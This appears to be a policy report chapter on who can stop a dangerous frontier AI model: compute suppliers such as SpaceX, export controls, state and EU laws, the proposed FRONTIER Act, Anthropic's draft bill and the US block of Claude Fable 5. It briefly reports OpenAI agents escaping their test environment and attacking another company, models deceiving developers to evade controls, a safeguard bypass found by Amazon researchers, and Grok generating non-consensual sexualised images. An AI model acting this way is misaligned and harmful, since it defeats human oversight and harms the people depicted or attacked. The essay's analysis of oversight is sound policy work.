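SpaceX is the only supplier whose chief has openly claimed a right to cut off a frontier developer for doing harm. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its older data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres and to combine different kinds of chip. xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

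Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff, was impressed, and would rent computing power to companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI harmed humanity. The programmer and blogger Willison, who quotes the posts, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not mention the condition, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract.

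SpaceX may not need a specific reason to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a financial newsletter, compared what the two companies had told the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the June terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, and after three months either company could leave on 90 days' notice. By October the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and as much as $120.5 billion in total. Either company could still leave for any reason on 90 days' notice, but not until early 2027.

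Ending the contract would be too slow in an emergency. The earliest exit under the October terms is around April 2027, and even then SpaceX would have to keep supplying a dangerous customer for three months after giving notice. By comparison, OpenAI's agents went from their first known misbehaviour to the attack on Hugging Face in about six weeks.

It is less clear whether SpaceX would want to refuse. In June it told the regulator that, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", so refusing might cost it little while chips are scarce. But Anthropic has since become its largest customer and, if Bloomberg has identified it correctly in SpaceX's accounts, provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. By November, renting to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's income, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI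 compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Suppliers could also use the power to refuse for purposes other than safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel when compute was scarce and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that either side could cancel, so SpaceX would lose income if compute became cheap, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. When someone else suggested that he could cripple Anthropic, he answered "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*.

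He may mean it. But if SpaceX did cut Anthropic off, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so out of concern for humanity, to get a better price or to help Grok. Since his own AI company has a failing safety grade, his judgement of Anthropic's safety would not carry much weight by itself.

### When cloud companies did cut a customer off

Cloud companies sometimes refuse to serve a customer. On January 10, 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, four days after a mob attacked the US Capitol. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and had concluded that Parler could not or would not remove such material. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores that weekend. Parler sued Amazon, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore service. Parler came back online with a smaller host about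 five weeks after Amazon dropped it.

Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again, using its own business records because it would not read the customer's data, and found support for parts of the story. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out soon after the story appeared and planned to use Amazon instead.

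Neither customer was an AI developer, but both cases show what leads a provider to refuse service. Each provider acted after a public scandal, mostly on evidence from outside its own company. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and journalists exposed what Unit 8200 was doing. Outsiders would have no such evidence of a secret training run until someone inside the AI company disclosed it.

A frontier developer would find it much harder to switch suppliers than Parler did. Many companies can host a website, and stored recordings fit on ordinary disks, but hardly anyone has 200,000 connected AI chips standing idle. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that plenty of AI compute exists outside the leading laboratories. Other customers are using most of it, though, so a developer would have to outbid them. A cloud company that refused could therefore delay a large training run by months, even if the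 developer eventually found another supplier. The cloud company would also give up far more money than Amazon lost by dropping Parler.

### What US law controls

The law can require suppliers to refuse sales they would otherwise make. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department has rewritten the details several times. A version issued in the Biden administration's last days would have limited sales to most of the world, but Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026. Taking a share of the proceeds gives the government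 a financial reason to approve sales, just as a cloud company has a financial reason to sell computing power.

The rules have been looser for renting chips than for buying them. In May 2025 the department warned that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a customer based in China would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A company that doesn't ask customers what they plan to train is unlikely to know this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted to let the department control remote access to chips in the same way as exports, but the bill also had to pass the Senate.

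Some chips reach China despite export controls, usually through resellers in other countries. Estimates of the number smuggled in 2024 ran from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand, so nobody knows how many get through. Epoch AI's figures for China are probably too low because they leave out smuggled chips.

Even perfect export controls would not stop a reckless American developer from buying chips. They screen customers by country and by links to foreign armed forces, so a California company with a failing safety grade can buy as many as it can afford.

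### Chinese chips and borrowed abilities

If American suppliers refuse a developer, it might use Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's. Each chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links more of them together, which uses more electricity. Export controls on chip-making equipment also limit how many chips Huawei can produce. The chips are good enough for some training. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu announced an image-generating model that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips, though such a model needs far less compute than a frontier language model.

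Zhipu is a good test of whether restricting supply works, because it is on the US Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. If the comparison is right, Zhipu was only months behind in one of the most dangerous abilities, despite years of restrictions.

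The restrictions may still have slowed Zhipu down. Without them, it might have been level, or ahead in more areas. Despite them, it may have used Huawei's chips, older stocks of American chips or machines rented abroad.

It may also have needed less compute than an American developer would. The committee cites federal findings that leading Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect huge numbers of answers from American models and trained their own models to imitate them. Such copying can reproduce some of the results of an expensive training run at a fraction of the cost, and a supplier would have trouble detecting it by counting chips.

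### Training a model and running one

Zhipu published its model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. Refusing Zhipu more chips would not stop people from using those copies. The committee reports that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, an amount that any cloud company would rent out without scrutiny.

American businesses use Chinese open-weight models widely. The committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months studying Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb told them it ran its own versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts. DoorDash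 had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so there was no sale to block.

The committee argues that an AI model is harder to remove than a foreign radio mast, because a company can download it once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model might take six months, but that model was embedded in a larger system, and the others may be much easier to replace. The chairmen warned that a full removal could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Both are Republicans who want the country to build American alternatives, and they chose three companies they knew used Chinese models. Their evidence shows that these models are easy and cheap to use, but it is weaker on how much American business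 as a whole has come to depend on them.

A cloud company could hardly enforce a ban on such models even if it wanted to. Heim and colleagues found that a provider can easily close a customer's account, but cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Without that access, Airbnb's provider would have trouble telling whether a Qwen model or an American one was answering guests.

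Compute providers have more control over the use of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and serving them took roughly half of its compute in 2025. If its suppliers cut it off, most of those people would lose access to its models the same day. Providers can refuse compute before a closed model is trained, and also afterwards for as long as the developer needs large data centres to serve its customers.

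Refusing computing power can stop an open model only before it is trained. After the developer publishes the weights, users can run copies on a few servers they already own. The committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. A supplier that cut off DeepSeek at that point could have hindered its next model, but not the one the attacker was using.

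## What can regulators do to stop a dangerous model?

A government, like a cloud company, cannot recall an open model after people have downloaded it. But it can make laws that apply to every developer in its territory, including xAI, a company that neither its own directors nor a cloud provider could easily stop.

Legislators can give regulators three kinds of power. The first is to require disclosure, such as published safety plans and accident reports. The second is to punish a developer after a model has done harm. The third is to block a model beforehand by forbidding its training, use or release. Only the power to block makes a regulator a gatekeeper in the full sense. Disclosure can alert investors and directors to a danger, and the threat of a fine gives managers a reason to be careful, but a developer that can tolerate the publicity and afford the fine may still go ahead.

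### The laws that already exist

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. Its strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

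The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The law covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it probably would not apply to a research model that an American company used only internally, like the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

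California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

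New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor's amendments removed that ban. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the amended law as much closer to California's.

Illinois added an outside check in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is good enough.

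| Law | Main duties start | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | No fixed number of days | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Yes, but not through approval before release |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
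| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. At full delivery, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX will cost it $1 million about every 14 minutes. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set heavier fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules, likewise finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that followed what companies already did became law.

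Supporters of the state laws think disclosure is the right place to start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that transparency laws hold companies to their own safety commitments.

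Under SB 53, a large developer that quietly broke its published framework would now be breaking Californian law, which is a real advantage. But the developer can change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training.

The reporting rules also have a large gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, but there were no reports of injuries. OpenAI might have had to report this under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the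 first to judge whether it did. Ziosi wants California to ensure the government hears about enough serious incidents, and changing this definition would be an obvious first step.

California may soon go beyond disclosure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 18 order in which Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, and kill switches. A new law, SB 813, lets the state approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers do not have to use them. Moses notes that no Californian law yet sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

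### Punishing xAI for Grok's images

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to have xAI's chatbot Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

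The new frontier AI laws were little use here, because the images did not meet the legal definition of a catastrophic risk. Regulators instead turned to older laws about online platforms, privacy and consumer protection. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its documents about Grok, then opened formal proceedings on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms.

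California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. On January 23, a group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding stronger protections.

X had already begun to change Grok on January 9, when it limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Critics saw this as selling the feature rather than fixing it. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user. The announcement came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and before any of these regulators had imposed a fine.

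It is hard to know which of them deserves the credit. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, and restored access within a few weeks after receiving assurances. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google on January 9 to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither did so, although both had dropped the much smaller network Parler within days in 2021. But NBC News reported in April that Apple had told senators it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had privately threatened to remove Grok. Apple had also rejected one version of the Grok app before accepting a later one.

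The changes were incomplete. In mid-January and again at the end of the month, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. X had restricted Grok's public account, where everyone could see the results, more than the private chatbot. In May, SpaceX's prospectus still listed Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk.

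In February the UK also brought into force a law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Ofcom had found that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act treated chatbots, and ministers promised to close that gap. In March the EU's member governments and the European Parliament both backed amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images.

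Regulators got a reckless feature restricted within about three weeks, mostly by threatening action. That is fast for governments, but Grok had made millions of images by then. Regulators also had unusually good evidence, because Grok had published its output where victims and journalists could see it. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the authorities might not find out until people fell ill.

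Lawsuits share this weakness. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The bill could deter carelessness that causes ordinary injuries, but no developer could pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine disclosure with a power to block. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte introduced it in July, and it had not become law by early December. The bill would sort developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers would have all the duties of the lower ones.

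| Tier | Who is in it (money counted over the past three years) | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each model it releases, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and obey emergency orders |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government, and regularly report risks from models it uses internally |
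| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO to assess its safety continuously |

The yearly audit would work much as in Illinois. An IVO's job would be harder because it would have to judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves a lot to judgement, so an IVO that expected a model to cure several diseases could approve a risk that many people would find unacceptable.

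IVOs could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and would cover models that a developer used only internally. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. The developer would have 14 days to answer each regular report, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the answer was good enough. Under the bill, later regulations would set out when a developer must make the changes an IVO recommends.

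A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and check that they were independent of the industry. Developers would still choose their own IVO, which might tempt IVOs to compete by being lenient. The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it largely removes the fear of liability that Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers relies on. Instead, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

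If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of that decision, which might come weeks after the first warning sign. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral, but would not have to act on one.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1. The developer would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order would end by April 15, after 45 days, and could end sooner after a hearing. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary would have to issue a final order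 with written findings before the provisional order ended. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it as often as necessary, with a new finding each time.

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing a case would not suspend the order. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

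An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer defy it. That could plausibly include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model, so the government could use compute providers to enforce its decision.

The bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident better than SB 53 did. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and orders could apply to an internal research model. But OpenAI's leaders did not connect the warning signs in time, and an IVO might have missed them too. Even if an IVO had noticed them, the Secretary would have had to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and agents stealing private code might not have met that test.

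In exchange, states would lose much of their power over frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill would override. An earlier draft, which Grande (2026) covered in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The July version would override only state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, but it has no end date. States could still protect children and enforce general consumer law, so most of what they did about Grok would remain legal.

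The FRONTIER Act also has competition. According to sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were then writing was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

### A rich company with nothing to sell

The bill's size tiers would miss one kind of dangerous developer. A new company could raise $15 billion from investors and spend $12 billion of it on AI over three years. If it had earned only $200 million, the bill would class it as large but not very large. It would have to publish a safety framework, register, report on its internal models and pay for a yearly audit, but no IVO would check whether the framework was any good.

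A company with no revenue would not count as large under the bill, so it would have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. It would have to publish a report on any model it released, but it could avoid that by releasing nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 with the stated aim of building superintelligent AI before selling any product. If such a company trained a model above the bill's threshold and did not release it, its main remaining duty would be to report its own critical safety incidents.

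Emergency orders would still apply, because they cover every frontier developer, but the Secretary would first have to learn about the danger. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, and an employee could do so. Without an IVO, an audit or regular reports, the government would depend largely on someone inside the company to report the danger.

xAI would not benefit from the gap, because the bill counts the revenue of a developer's parent and sister companies, and SpaceX's revenue is far above $5 billion. If xAI were still independent, it might have stayed out of the top tier for longer.

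Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare small companies, which makes sense for a university laboratory or a start-up with twenty staff. A company that spends $12 billion on AI does not need the same protection. Congress could cover such a company by dropping the revenue test for the top tier and keeping the spending test. The Under Secretary could not do this by regulation, because the bill would only allow the thresholds to go up. California and Illinois have a similar problem, since their duties for large developers start at $500 million of annual revenue, however much the company spends.

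Even the largest developers would not need an IVO straight away. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the first suitable licence is issued. Leading developers have released several generations of models in less time. The emergency powers have no such delay.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluation, override some state laws, and let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

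The FRONTIER Act would keep a model blocked while the government and the developer argued about it, whereas Anthropic's draft would let it stay in use. A mistaken order would therefore hurt the developer first under the FRONTIER Act, while a mistaken delay would hurt the public first under Anthropic's draft. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but only after officials have prepared a case, and few judges know much about AI.

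Hashim (2026) sets out the critics' case against the bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and could certify themselves as qualified. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules, even though Anthropic itself expects AI to improve extremely quickly.

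Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a model alone. This omission may matter less than it sounds, because the government's petition would focus on the harm of inaction. His other main objection is that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, by ruling out other legal routes. The FRONTIER Act would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk, but would give the Secretary a much faster power in return.

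Hashim acknowledges that Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its treatment of company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. The hardest part of the draft to defend is the lack of any power to update standards. A court hearing protects a developer from an unfair order, but freezing the rules for evaluators offers no such protection and mainly shields developers from stricter evaluation.

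Anthropic stood by the general approach. A spokesperson described the bill as a version of the "sensible policies" that the company had been proposing publicly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that those proposals included letting governments block dangerous models. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

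Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department had used export controls to force its model Fable 5 off the market. The Institute for Law & AI called this use of export controls a "de facto licensing regime". Hashim, though critical of the bill, sees it as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about rules aimed at itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

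That fear extends beyond Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have the final say on emergency orders and appoint the Under Secretary who licensed the IVOs. A Secretary could use a thin pretext to block a company the president disliked, and the company might lose weeks of business before a court heard the case. The Secretary could also ignore an IVO's warning about a company the president favoured. The bill would let a developer challenge an unjustified order in court, but it would give the public no comparable way to challenge a failure to act.

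## What happened when the US government did block a model?

The US government has already blocked a frontier model without needing a new law such as the FRONTIER Act. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

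### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Without safeguards, the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations that wanted to protect their own systems. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against such uses, and Anthropic offered it to everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected.

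But some officials already distrusted the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report about Anthropic's earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

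The immediate reason for the block came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon say Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

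Accounts of June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

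Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use the models. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreigners in California as well as people abroad, and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown.

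Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter that stops the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine its most capable models before release, to tell officials quickly about serious misuse, and to provide compute for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune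 (2026) reported.

### Was Anthropic reckless?

The government had a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards, and outsiders had got past some of those safeguards within days. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none was more capable than Mythos. The government wanted time to strengthen its defences before anything that capable came out.

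A source familiar with the government's thinking went further and accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The source said that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, but that the company dismissed it as an isolated case. That is an accusation of recklessness, of knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it.

Anthropic replied that the risk was not serious. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

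Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. But officials could easily check whether other models had the same abilities. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the order was a wrongful refusal, because it removed Fable 5 while leaving tools that were just as useful to attackers on sale.

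On June 12, though, officials could not be sure how far the bypass went. Fable 5 had abilities that the public could not get elsewhere, so a small hole in its safeguards might have led to a larger one. A pause of a few days to find out seems defensible. Keeping the model off the market for more than two weeks is harder to justify, unless the tests revealed something worse than Anthropic has described.

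The order was also badly suited to the danger. As written, it would have barred a British hospital from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. It blocked the model for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his complaint that the same administration wanted to export advanced AI chips to China.

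Others thought Anthropic itself was to blame. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. But if officials punish developers for describing dangers frankly, the next developer may say less about what its model can do.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, seemed to have much less to lose by reporting what its researchers had found than by cutting Anthropic off, and it could leave the decision to officials. A supplier that would never refuse a customer may therefore still be a useful source of information for a regulator. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and a company could use such reports to hurt a rival. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

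### An order with few reasons

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity or the conversation with Jassy, and relied on the department's general powers over exports. The lack of detail made the decision hard to dispute, because Anthropic had to work out for itself what it had supposedly done wrong.

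Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that it is unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer. The user receives text, while the model stays on the company's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In a June 18 letter to the department, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) warned that the order raised important questions for the whole American AI industry.

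Negotiation ended the dispute, so the legal question is still open. A company whose best product is off the market has a strong reason to settle quickly, even if it would probably win in court a year later. Officials can therefore win substantial concessions with a power they may not legally have. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be almost as fast, but a court could eventually review them.

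Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had worked with the administration for weeks on a more orderly approach, which President Trump adopted in an executive order on June 2. The order was meant to promote innovation and security in advanced AI, and it set up a clearinghouse for federal agencies to deal with software vulnerabilities. But an executive order cannot give agencies powers that Congress has not granted. When officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn ten days after the order, they used the export rules.

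The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more smoothly. It asked OpenAI for a limited preview before the public release in July, and because OpenAI agreed, the request needed no legal authority. This was a better way to screen a model because the checks came before hundreds of millions of people were using it.

But by the time OpenAI released the model to everyone, the whole industry had seen what happened to Fable 5. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. A request backed by that kind of threat can protect the public when the danger is real. It also leaves no formal decision for a court to review, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials treated two companies by the same standard.

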